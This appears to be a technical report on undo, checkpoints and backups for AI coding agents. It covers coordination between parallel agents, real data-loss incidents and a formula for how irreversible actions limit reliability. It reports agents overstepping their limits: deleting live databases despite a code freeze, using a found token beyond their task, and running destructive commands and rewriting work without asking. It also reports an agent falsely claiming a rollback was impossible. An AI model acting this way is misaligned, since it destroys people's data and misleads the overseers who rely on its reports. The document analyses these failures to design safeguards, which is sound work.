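The fixed order stops repairs from setting off further repairs forever. Suppose x and y both start at 8, and one agent has to set x to half of y while another has to set y to half of x. If they work at the same time, both write 4. If each then reacted to the other's change, they would both write 2, then 1, and never stop. With a fixed order, only the second agent reacts. It changes y to 2, which gives the same result as if the agents had taken turns.

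The researchers tested ten pairs of conflicting tasks, running each pair ten times with each method.

| Method | Average speed, ten pairs | Time in the trial-copy example | Result in that example |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent after the other | 1× | 50.2 s | Correct |
| Both at once, no coordination | About 1.5× | 31.8 s | Wrong |
| Locking shared data | 1.04× | 53.1 s | Correct |
| Cancelling and retrying after a conflict | 0.93× | 63.7 s | Correct |
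| CoAgent | 1.4× | 32.8 s | Correct |

Without coordination, only 13% of runs ended correctly. Locking saved almost no time because the agents often waited for each other until one had to start again. Retrying used 1.83 times as many tokens as taking turns, while CoAgent used 1.15 times as many. In the trial-copy example, B needed only one command to correct the version. CoAgent's success rate was about 5% below that of taking turns, because in five of its 100 runs an agent misjudged whether a notification mattered.

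Lyu and colleagues chose every pair of tasks so that the agents would conflict, and no test had more than two agents. Retrying would waste less where conflicts are rarer. CoAgent guarantees only the result that the agents would have reached by taking turns, so if A had installed another faulty version, CoAgent would have passed it on to B.

The method depends on knowing what each agent reads, which ordinary shell commands do not declare. Lyu and colleagues mention that another system, S-Bus, reconstructed agents' reads from network traffic but missed 74% of them in a software-repair test. CoAgent therefore uses a separate agent to build tools with the necessary declarations. Over 71 cloud-repair tasks, that agent built 25 tools, including 12 that make changes and can undo them.

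### When one agent's undo reaches another's work

Undo in coding tools has sometimes reversed too many agents' changes or too few. *In 2.0 undo checkpoint is not agent-independent*, a user's post on Cursor's forum, reported that in version 2.0, released in late 2025, undoing one agent's changes also undid those of every other active agent. A reply called this a "critical regression" and suggested a newer version. In March 2026, another user reported the opposite problem in *Incomplete rollback to the checkpoint when working with subagents*. Restoring a checkpoint reversed the main agent's edits but not its subagents' edits, which left the project in a state that no agent had ever worked with. A reply called it a known issue.

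Rewinding one Claude Code session normally leaves another session's edits alone, but Anthropic notes that it can affect them when both sessions have changed the same file.

*Agent parallel subagents overwrite dirty worktree*, a Cursor user's report from July 2026, describes a more damaging case. Several subagents edited the same directory at once and overwrote each other's changes. According to the user, the attempted recovery then ran git commands that discard uncommitted changes, which destroyed earlier work and policy files that had never been committed. The agent then rewrote the lost work without asking. The reply attributed the damage to the lack of coordination between subagents and a setting that let the agent run commands without approval.

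It recommended giving each task its own worktree, a separate working directory that shares the repository's history. Anthropic offers the same for parallel Claude Code sessions. An agent can then reset its own files without affecting the others', at least until someone merges the work. But as Lyu and colleagues point out, git detects only textual conflicts when it merges. If one agent renames a function and another writes new code that calls it by the old name, git can merge both changes without reporting a conflict and leave a program that doesn't run.

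## Data-loss incidents and keeping backups out of the agent's reach

A checkpoint is useful only if it survives the error it is meant to undo. In several incidents in 2025 and 2026, agents deleted live data, and in two of the best-documented ones the same operation seemed to delete the backups too.

### The Replit deletion

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin was building an app with Replit's agent for SaaStr, his community for people who run software companies. After nine days, the agent deleted the app's live database, which held records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies. According to SaaStr, Lemkin had ordered a code freeze and warned the agent eleven times in capital letters. The agent needed no special credentials to delete the data because Replit then used a single database for testing and live data, and the agent could write to it.

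The agent falsely told Lemkin that a rollback could not restore the database and that it had destroyed every version. On 18 July, the same day he announced the deletion, Lemkin wrote in a post reproduced by LatestLY that the rollback had worked. Fortune (2025) describes the recovery as manual, which may mean only that he started it himself. The Stack pointed out that Replit's quick-start guide already said rollbacks covered database changes, but according to SaaStr, the agent had no access to Replit's documentation.

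Replit then gave the agent that access and separated test data from live data. Lemkin's rollback had recovered the live data only because it was in the same database as the test data. Since the separation, live data has depended on its own backups.

### Two cases where the backups seemed to go too

DataTalks.Club runs free courses in data engineering. Its founder, Alexey Grigorev, managed its servers with Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud resources to match a written description. Terraform keeps a list of the resources it manages, called the state file. Grigorev's *How I Dropped Our Production Database* (2026) describes how the platform disappeared on 26 February:

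1. Grigorev had changed computers and left the state file on the old one. Terraform found nothing on its list and began to build everything a second time.
2. He stopped it and told his agent, Claude Code, to delete the duplicates.
3. He copied over the old state file so that the agent could compare the two sets of resources. Without his noticing, the agent put the old file in place of the current one.
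4. The agent decided that it would be simpler to delete the duplicates through Terraform. But the list now described the live platform, so Terraform deleted that, along with the database and its snapshots.

The database held two and a half years of students' work. When Grigorev asked where it was, the agent correctly answered that it was gone. Amazon's control panel showed no snapshots. To get a quick answer from Amazon's support staff, Grigorev had to buy a support plan that added about 10% to his bill. The staff found a snapshot that he could not see and restored it 24 hours after the deletion.

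The other case involved PocketOS, which makes reservation and payment software for car-rental companies. On 24 April 2026, a Cursor agent using Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the company's live database, as the founder reported the next day (Crane, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*). The agent had been working on a problem in the test environment. According to Railway, which hosted the database, the agent found an access token in a file on the user's machine and used it to delete the disk that held the live data (Abdelwahab, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*). The token was valid for everything in the account.

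TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* adds that the request needed no confirmation and that the backups were on the same disk. The newest copy Crane could find was three months old. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reports that Railway at first indicated it could not recover the data. Railway kept off-site backups in case of fires and hardware failures, and by 27 April it had restored the data, apparently in full. Abdelwahab says the deletion had only made the customer's own backups look unavailable.

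In all three cases, the first information about recovery was too pessimistic, whether it came from the agent, a control panel or the provider. So it makes sense to ask the provider before rebuilding by hand. But Grigorev and Crane were lucky, since their data survived in copies they had not known about and could not restore themselves.

Antipov (2026) reports in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame") that Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test one in July 2026, and that backups saved only part of the data. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which agents did damage without any attacker. Cyera sells protection against such damage. The count is also weak evidence of how often these incidents happen, because nobody knows how many agents ran without one.

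### Separate credentials

Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of deleting a company's database in a given year, and the backup has a 2% chance of being unusable. If these events are independent, the company has a one in 5,000 chance of losing both. If the request that deletes the database also deletes the backup, the chance is at least one in 100.

Instructions do not keep backups out of an agent's reach, as Lemkin's eleven warnings showed. Confirmation prompts may not either, because an agent can often answer them or switch them off. Grigorev lost his platform to a Terraform command run with automatic approval. Limits on the agent's credentials are much harder to get around.

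Railway offers tokens for a whole account, a workspace or a project, and a project token can be limited to one environment. A token limited to the test environment could not have deleted PocketOS's live disk. Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's design did not make it obvious which kind to choose. A narrow token gives little protection if the agent can read a file containing a broader one, so the broader one has to be kept off the agent's machine.

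The safest arrangement is for a second account to copy the data from the live system, and for the live system to hold no credentials for that account. An agent with full control of the live system could then corrupt the data and stop new copies, but it could not delete the old ones. Someone also needs to receive an alert when copies stop arriving.

Even a consumer service can provide some of this separation. In November 2026, William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to renumber some pages, and it deleted his syllabus and a year of lecture notes. He recovered the files through Dropbox, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*.

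### Backups that nobody can change

After the deletion, Grigorev set up backups that Terraform does not manage and put copies in Amazon S3 with versioning turned on, so S3 keeps the earlier version of any file that is deleted or overwritten. He also turned on deletion protection for the database, but he notes that a command can turn it off. An agent with his full permissions could run that command, and could also delete the old versions in S3.

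A retention lock closes this gap. When a copy is made, the owner sets an end date for the lock, and until then the storage service rejects every request to change or delete the copy. In the strictest form, even the account's owner cannot change or delete it. A lock would have preserved Grigorev's snapshots even though his agent was acting with his own access.

Until the lock expires, the company has to pay to store the copy, even if it made the copy by mistake, and cannot remove a customer's personal data from it. The lock also does nothing about silent errors, since it protects a damaged copy just as it protects a good one.

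### Delayed deletion

With delayed deletion, or soft deletion, the service hides the data at once but erases it later. Abdelwahab describes how Railway schedules a disk's deletion for 48 hours later and returns the disk to normal if someone cancels in time.

Railway's 48-hour delay did not protect PocketOS because it applied only to deletions made on Railway's website. Deletions requested directly by programs took effect immediately. *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on Railway's support forum, records an earlier loss through the same gap. A customer asks for help with a disk deleted on 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS incident, and a Railway employee replies that the deletion was immediate and permanent. Railway (2026) announced on 1 May that the delay now covered both routes, and it also delays the deletion of backups.

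The delay helps only if someone notices in time. If the time to discovery follows an exponential distribution, the chance that a window of length W ends before discovery is e^(−W/m), where m is the average time to discovery. The table compares Railway's 48 hours with two longer windows that Replit offers for restoring live databases.

| Window | Discovery takes 1 day on average | Discovery takes 7 days on average |
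|---|---|---|
| 48 hours | 13.5% | 75% |
| 7 days | 0.09% | 37% |
| 28 days | Practically 0 | 1.8% |

People usually notice within minutes that a whole database is missing, so 48 hours is probably enough time to recover it, but that is much too short for damage that goes unnoticed at first. Delayed deletion of a disk also doesn't protect against an agent that leaves the disk in place and empties the tables on it.

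### Point-in-time recovery

To recover emptied or altered tables, the company needs the point-in-time restore described earlier. Replit lets users return a live database to any second within a set window, which is seven days by default and can be as short as six hours. Users can also switch the feature off, so an agent should not have access to that setting.

This safeguard would now apply to a case like Lemkin's if an agent somehow reached the live data. Replit also offers daily backups, which cost less and do not depend on that window.

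A restore replaces the live data, and Replit warns that after one, users can go further back but not forward again. Someone who picks the wrong time could lose good data for no benefit. It is safer to restore into a second database, where the service allows it, and compare it with the live one before changing anything.

### How much work is lost, and for how long

Engineers judge a backup system by how much recent work a failure can destroy and how long recovery takes. The limits a company sets for these are called the recovery point objective and the recovery time objective.

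With nightly backups, a deletion at a random time destroys 12 hours of work on average and 24 at worst. Grigorev's case was close to the worst, because Amazon made his backup at 2 a.m. and the agent deleted the database at about 11 p.m. If Amazon restored that morning's backup, students lost up to 21 hours of submissions. The restoration took another 24 hours. PocketOS's restoration took up to three days, and the company would have lost three months of records without Railway's offsite copy.

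More frequent copies reduce only part of the loss when an error goes unnoticed. Suppose the agent strips the postcodes at noon on Monday and someone notices at noon on Thursday. Restoring the copy from 2 a.m. on Monday discards 82 hours of everybody's work: 10 from before the error and 72 from after it. Point-in-time recovery to 11:59 a.m. on Monday saves the 10 hours but still discards the 72. Restoring the old data into a separate database and copying back only the postcodes preserves the week's orders, but it takes longer and requires knowing exactly what the agent damaged.

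### Rehearsing a restore

Grigorev had relied on backups that he had never fully tested. A program now builds a new database from the latest backup every night, which takes 20 to 30 minutes. It runs a simple query to check that the data is readable, then stops the database and keeps it until the next night. After another deletion, he would only have to start this copy and direct users to it, which would cut the restoration time from a day to perhaps a few minutes. He could still lose up to a day of data.

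The query counts the rows in one table, so it would not detect damaged postcodes. A better rehearsal would also compare some values with known correct ones.

The UK's Ministry of Justice tells its support staff to have teams rehearse a restore outside the live system before attempting the real one. Its user guide also tells teams to check that a snapshot belongs to the right database, because a restore carries over the old database's credentials and encryption key.

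In October 2026, the makers of a Swedish television series lost the finished edit of a whole season and had to cut it again from the raw footage. The cause is disputed. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* cites a newspaper's sources, who blamed an AI agent, and a programme director, who blamed a failed backup system. *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026) reports that the broadcaster, TV4, denies that AI was responsible. Rehearsing a restore might have exposed the faulty backup, whoever deleted the files.

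### Who should be able to start a restore

The agent can choose what to restore faster than anyone else, and it has a record of what it did. Letting it choose is reasonable in a sandbox, where a bad choice destroys only its own work, and AgentRewind did well with this approach. Letting it restore live data is riskier, because it could erase a week of other people's work while trying to fix one table. Lemkin's agent was wrong about whether a restore was possible at all, and Abdelwahab observes that agents tend to carry on after a mistake and sometimes make it worse.

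A harness can automatically restore an earlier state when a check fails, which is fast and does not depend on the agent's judgement. This works well for a sandbox or a database branch that only the agent has changed. On a shared database, a failed check does not show how many valid changes a restore would discard.

Current services leave the decision to restore live data to people. Replit limits restores to users who can already edit the database, and for daily backups it makes them type "restore". Railway emails a restoration link to the workspace's administrators, according to a reply in *Attach and detach on a soft-deleted volume didn't work as expected*. These steps keep an agent out only if it is not logged in as one of those people and cannot read their email.

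Waiting for a person takes time, especially at night, but the harness can do most of the preparation. It can cut off the agent's access, stop the application from accepting changes and restore the backup into a new database. The person then compares the restored database with the current one and decides whether to switch. For this, the harness needs permission to read backups and create databases, but not to delete or overwrite either. The agent itself should not have read access to backups, because they contain every customer's data.

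## How the share of irreversible actions limits reliability

A backup can restore a deleted database, but an email can't be taken back once a customer has read it. The more often an agent takes irreversible actions like this, the more chances it has to make a mistake that can't be repaired. A short formula gives the resulting limit on reliability, and relaxing its assumptions one at a time shows which other factors affect reliability in practice.

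### The ceiling

Suppose recovery works perfectly wherever it can work at all. The agent repairs every error on a reversible step, while any error on an irreversible step ruins the task. (Reversible steps here include read-only ones, and compensable ones if the user accepts the cost of offsetting them.) If a share f of the n steps is irreversible, the agent has to get fn steps right the first time:

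P(success) ≤ (1 − ε)^(fn)

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) estimates that 0.8% of agents' tool calls are irreversible. At that share (f = 0.008), the 100-step example contains 0.8 irreversible steps on average, and recovery can raise the success rate from 13.3% to at most 98.4%. With f = 0.1, the ceiling is 81.7%.

When failures are rare, the chance of failure is roughly εfn, the expected number of wrong irreversible actions. Halving the share of irreversible steps therefore helps as much as halving the error rate on those steps.

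The table shows roughly how many steps a task can have before the ceiling drops below a given success rate, at ε = 0.02.

| Success rate needed | No recovery (f = 1) | f = 0.1 | f = 0.008 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Less than 1 | 5 | 62 |
| 90% | 5 | 52 | 650 |
| 50% | 34 | 340 | 4,300 |

With perfect recovery, an agent can complete tasks 1/f times as long at the same success rate, which is 125 times as long at f = 0.008. But a task with a 99% chance of success is always about 1/69 as long as one with a 50% chance, whatever the values of ε and f. If an agent completes half of its 4,300-step tasks, a company that can accept only one failure in 100 could not give it a 70-step task.

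### When the number of irreversible actions is fixed

The ceiling falls with length only if longer tasks contain more irreversible actions. If a task has m irreversible actions, the ceiling is (1 − ε)^m, however many other steps it has. In the customer-database example, a company with good snapshots can undo everything except the email to all customers. If the agent sends that email with a single command, the ceiling is 98% whether the migration takes 100 steps or 10,000. By contrast, an agent that answers support requests sends a reply to each one, so its ceiling falls with every request it handles.

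An average share can hide this difference. Suppose 92% of a company's 100-step tasks contain no irreversible actions and the other 8% contain ten each. The average is still 0.8 per task, and the average ceiling is 98.5%, almost the same as before. But all the failures now occur in the 8% of tasks with irreversible actions, where the ceiling is 81.7%.

The limit is stricter for an agent that never stops. *REVERSAL-BENCH* (Shaik and Venkataraman, 2026) studies simulated robots that learn by trial and error without anyone resetting the scene. If the risk of a permanent failure at each step never drops below some fixed level, the chance of avoiding one shrinks towards zero as the robot keeps running. The chance stays above zero only if the risk falls fast enough. For example, an agent that starts with a 2% risk and halves it after each irreversible action has a 96% chance of never failing permanently.

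### Errors that stay hidden

The ceiling assumes that the agent repairs an error on a reversible step before anything irreversible depends on it. A silent error breaks this assumption. After the agent strips the zeros from the postcodes, it can still restore them, but it can't recall 40,000 letters that it posted to the damaged addresses before anyone noticed.

Suppose every error stays hidden for d steps, and any irreversible action in that time makes it permanent. An error is then fatal if its own step or any of the next d steps is irreversible, which has a probability of 1 − (1 − f)^(d+1). The ceiling becomes

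(1 − ε(1 − (1 − f)^(d+1)))^n

With f = 0.008 and d = 10, the share of errors that are fatal rises from 0.8% to 8.5%, and the ceiling for the 100-step example falls from 98.4% to about 84%. With f = 0.1, the ceiling falls from about 82% to 25%. Even for a task with a single irreversible action, the ceiling falls from 98% to 80%, because the ten steps before that action also have to be right.

This calculation is pessimistic because an email about invoices does no harm if the hidden error is in the postcodes. But errors can stay hidden for much longer than ten steps. In 88 of the failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied, the median distance from the original fault to the failing output was 5.5 steps, the mean was 17.9 and the maximum was 126. Long delays matter most because they give an error more time to affect an irreversible action. If every error in the 100-step example stayed hidden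 for 5.5 steps, the ceiling would be 90%, and at 17.9 steps it would be 75%. Delays are probably longer in failed runs than in runs where the agent recovers.

### Errors the agent never repairs

Perfect repair of reversible errors is also unrealistic. Let u be the share of reversible errors that the agent never repairs, because nobody notices them, no good checkpoint survives or the agent makes the same mistake on every retry. An error is then fatal if it occurs on an irreversible step, or if it occurs on a reversible step and the agent fails to repair it:

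P(success) ≈ (1 − ε(f + (1 − f)u))^n

If 0.8% of actions are irreversible (f = 0.008) and the agent fails to repair 5% of its reversible errors (u = 0.05), the 100-step example succeeds about 89% of the time. Failed repairs cause about six times as many failures as irreversible actions do. The two cause equal numbers of failures when u = f/(1 − f), so irreversible actions become the main cause of failure here only if the agent repairs more than 99.2% of its reversible errors.

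The table gives success rates for the 100-step example. They account for errors the agent makes while redoing a step, which lowers the rates slightly.

| Reversible errors never repaired (u) | f = 0 | f = 0.008 | f = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 98.4% | 81.7% |
| 5% | 90.3% | 88.9% | 74.5% |
| 20% | 66.5% | 65.7% | 56.6% |
| 50% | 36.2% | 35.9% | 32.8% |

If an agent leaves 20% of its reversible errors unrepaired and 0.8% of its actions are irreversible, removing every irreversible action would raise its success rate by less than one percentage point. Leaving only 5% of its reversible errors unrepaired would raise the rate by 23 points.

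Nobody has measured u directly, and the available evidence is mixed. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) found that agents' accuracy per step never recovered after the first error, which suggests a u close to 1 for agents whose intermediate steps nobody checks. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) suggests a lower value. Three annotators found 381 errors in 50 failed runs but marked only one per run as critical, so most errors were not decisive even in failed runs. The ratio 50/381, or 13%, is not an estimate of u, because the sample leaves out successful runs and a run with one critical error may contain others that would have been fatal on their own. The value of u probably depends mostly on how much checking the harness does. The desktop agents that noticed fewer than half of the errors they inherited would be near the bottom of the table.

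### Irreversible errors that do little harm

Assuming that every wrong irreversible action ruins the task makes the ceiling too low. A spelling mistake in an email rarely does, and a second email can largely make up for a wrong link. If half of the errors on irreversible steps do no lasting harm, the ceiling for f = 0.1 rises from 81.7% to 90.4%.

Many errors fall between harmless and fatal. If an agent books the wrong flight and recovers all but €260, the trip can still go ahead, and whether the task succeeded depends on the user's budget. In such cases, expected loss is a more useful estimate than success rate.

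### How many actions are irreversible?

Anthropic's estimate that 0.8% of tool calls are irreversible comes from a random sample of 998,481 calls that customers' agents made through its public API in late 2025 and early 2026. Anthropic had Claude classify the calls and gave emailing a customer as an example of an irreversible one. Claude could see the conversation up to each call, but Anthropic could not link separate requests into complete runs, so it could not tell whether irreversible calls were spread evenly across tasks or concentrated in a few. Claude also could not see whether a customer had a backup, or whether a call was part of a test with no real effects.

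Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the calls. Coding agents make many small, reversible edits, and long runs contribute more calls to the sample than short ones. The share of irreversible actions could be much higher in other work. Waghmare and Sufi replayed 1,209 harmless runs from two benchmarks, including the simulated customer-service tasks of τ²-bench. Their classifier would have flagged 1,904 of 8,761 calls, or 22%, for approval. That figure is not directly comparable with Anthropic's, because the classifier also flags compensable actions, actions that are merely hard to undo, and some messages that could leak data.

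Counting tools instead of calls gives an even higher share. Waghmare and Sufi labelled 115 of the 536 tools in their draft list, or 21.5%, as irreversible. At f = 0.215, the ceiling for the 100-step example would be 65%. But agents use some tools more often than others, and an agent that reads 50 files and then sends a message makes 51 calls with only two tools. The labels are also uncertain. When Sufi reviewed a sample with an AI system's help, only 75 of 148 ratings matched the list, and 67 of the others put the tool in a less reversible class.

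A tool may not fit a single label of "reversible" or "irreversible". Waghmare and Sufi typed drafts into web pages, closed the tab and tried to recover the text. Whether they could depended on the browser and the page. Reopening the tab restored an unsaved draft in a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox, but not in Safari. All three browsers lost drafts written in a rich-text editor.

*How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, covers 177,436 public tools that use the Model Context Protocol. A language model sorted them by whether they read data, analyse it or act on something outside the agent. Between November 2024 and February 2026, action tools rose from 27% to 65% of downloads. Among tools from registered companies, they rose from 21% to 71%. Most of the growth came from general tools for operating a browser or a computer. The number of tool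 servers that can make payments grew from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026.

These figures do not show that f has more than doubled, because they also count actions that are easy to undo, such as editing a file. Stein also had download counts for only about a fifth of the servers, and counted each download as one use of every tool on the server, whether or not an agent called it. Stein leaves measuring reversibility to future work, and the developers' own labels cover too few of the tools that can change data to measure it now. The growth of general tools will make measurement harder, because an agent can use the same mouse click to open a page or to place an order.

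### Why a share of calls is not a share of harm

Irreversible calls can cause most of the damage even when f is small. Suppose a wrong reversible call takes one minute to redo, a wrong irreversible call causes 1,000 minutes of work, and both kinds go wrong equally often. If f = 0.008, irreversible calls are 0.8% of all calls but account for 89% of the expected loss. At a 2% error rate, a million calls would include about 160 wrong irreversible ones. Anthropic similarly notes that the riskiest actions in its sample were rare, but that a single error could have serious consequences.

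How much each call does also matters. The agent in the customer-database example can email 40,000 people with one command. Sending the emails one at a time would take 40,000 irreversible calls, so using one command greatly reduces f, but a wrong link would reach the same number of people either way.

Wang and colleagues describe a run in a simulated software company that shows that just a few actions can matter. The agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find a code repository, then copy it and start a server. It was logged in to the company chat as an administrator, and it renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for an answer. Only two of its 98 actions, the renaming and the misdirected message, changed anything outside the agent, and restoring the agent's own state would not have undone either of them.

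### A theory of changed requests

An agent may also have to undo correct work because the user changes the request halfway through. Zhai and colleagues developed a theory of this case using the four classes of action described at the start of this report. They define a task's reversibility ratio as the share of its available tools that are read-only or reversible. Under their irreversibility cost principle, a past action that conflicts with the new request imposes an unavoidable cost if it is compensable, and makes the request impossible to satisfy fully if it is irreversible.

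The principle follows directly from the definitions, but it matters in practice because a better model cannot lower these costs once the agent has acted. Zhai and colleagues also claim that at least a share 1 − ρ of the steps in a run will have unavoidable costs, where ρ is the reversibility ratio. That does not follow, because ρ counts tools rather than steps, and an agent may rarely call its irreversible tools. Even when it does, the action causes no problem if it still fits the new request.

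To decide how far to go back, Zhai and colleagues propose an earliest-conflict rule:

1. Go through the run from the beginning and find the first compensable or irreversible action that conflicts with the new request.
2. Return to the state just before that action, undoing or offsetting what came after it where possible.
3. Plan the rest of the task again from there.

This choice minimizes discarded work and compensation, because any later starting point would keep the conflicting action, and any earlier one would discard more work and require at least as much compensation. The rule is similar to the one in Rollback-Induced Reflection, since both select the latest state without the problem. They can select different states when there are several problems, because a state free of the latest obstacle may still contain an earlier conflict.

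The proof covers only plans that undo everything after a certain point. If the agent booked a restaurant that no longer suits the user and then a hotel that still does, the rule requires cancelling both. A harness that tracks which actions depend on which could keep the hotel booking.

### The StreamBench experiment

Zhai and colleagues tested the rule on StreamBench, their set of three simulated tasks: planning an event, arranging a trip and publishing a report. Each task had 13 to 15 steps. Right after the agent's first compensable or irreversible action, the user changed the request in a way that contradicted that action. For example, after the agent sent out a proposal for an indoor dinner, the user asked for an outdoor barbecue. A language model scored the results from 1 to 5. The table shows averages over 144 runs per method with DeepSeek-V3.

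| Response to the change | Quality | Earlier actions discarded | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Know the final request from the start | 3.79 | 0 | 77,000 |
| Undo everything and restart | 3.17 | 11.4 | 117,000 |
| Earliest-conflict rule | 3.07 | 0.8 | 137,000 |
| Add the change to the request and carry on | 2.78 | 0 | 137,000 |
| Ignore the change | 1.99 | 0 | 110,000 |

The rule gave about the same quality as a restart and discarded far fewer actions, but it used 17% more tokens. Its advantage would be greater where each discarded action is slow or costs money to cancel.

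The results only partly support the idea that less reversible tasks are harder to adapt. With fully reversible tools, the rule scored 3.70, which was 0.19 below an agent that knew the final request from the start. The gap grew to 0.77 when a quarter of the tools were compensable or irreversible, then narrowed to 0.68 at half and 0.44 at three-quarters. In those last two settings, simply carrying on with the new request did as well as the rule or slightly better. Results also depended on the model. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the rule scored 2.07, ignoring the change scored 2.08, and restarting scored 2.48.

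The experiment tests changed requests, not agents' errors. Errors are harder to handle, partly because a silent one may go unnoticed, whereas a user announces a changed request at once. The real mistake may also come before the first conflicting action, in which case the rule does not roll back far enough.

### Design changes that raise the limit

Making a tool reversible lowers f without making the agent more accurate. Shaik and Venkataraman showed this with a simulated robot arm that moved objects on a table. As the targets moved closer to the edge, the share of runs that ended with the object permanently out of reach rose from 10% to 95%. They then added a shelf just below the edge, within the arm's reach. Objects left the table just as often, but none was permanently lost.

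Saving a copy of the old data lets an agent undo an overwrite, but this helps only if overwriting is a common problem. In the runs that Waghmare and Sufi replayed, agents added text to files 59 times, and only 15 of these additions met the conditions for an exact restore. Saving a copy beforehand would have reduced approval requests in harmless runs from 1,904 to 1,903.

Placing irreversible actions last gives more time to notice hidden errors before those actions occur. Suppose a 100-step task contains ten irreversible actions and errors stay hidden for ten steps. If every tenth step is irreversible, an irreversible action always occurs before anyone notices an error, and the success rate is 13.3%, the same as with no recovery. If the same ten actions come at the end, only errors in the last 20 steps are fatal, and the success rate rises to 66.8%.

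The order also makes it easier to respond to a changed request. Zhai and colleagues simulated such changes with a scripted program in place of the language model. When the change arrived before the first compensable or irreversible action, no work was discarded. When it arrived after the last one, all the methods ended with similar quality, and even a full restart could not repair everything.

A check before an irreversible step lowers the error rate where errors matter most and takes much less work than checking every step. The table adds one change at a time to the same task. It uses the verifier from the earlier example, which passes 10% of wrong work and rejects 5% of correct work, on the assumption that the agent redoes whatever the verifier rejects.

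| Design | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ten irreversible actions, spread evenly | 13.3% |
| All ten at the end | 66.8% |
| Also a check of the earlier work before the first of them | 79.8% |
| Also a check of each irreversible action before it runs | 95.6% |
| Also five of the ten made reversible | 96.7% |

Making half of the actions reversible would raise the success rate from 66.8% to 73.9% without any checks, but it adds little once the checks are in place. All these figures assume that the agent repairs all other errors and that the verifier's mistakes are independent of the agent's. An agent cannot always leave its irreversible actions until the end, since it may need a supplier's reply to an order before it can plan the next step.

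The harness also needs to recognise which steps need a check. POLAR does this by searching for a way to undo each call. As a simpler baseline, Kang and colleagues asked a language model for a one-word answer on whether a call was reversible. Anthropic uses a broader test in auto mode, a setting for its coding agent. A second model judges each action before it runs and tries to stop dangerous ones the user did not intend, so the others can run without a person's approval.

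Asking a person about every action that is not fully reversible would interrupt most tasks. In the runs that Waghmare and Sufi replayed, agents had successfully completed 770 harmless tasks, and only 119 of these would have finished without a request for approval. People who have to approve so many correct actions may stop checking them carefully, which would raise the error rate on the few steps where a mistake is permanent.
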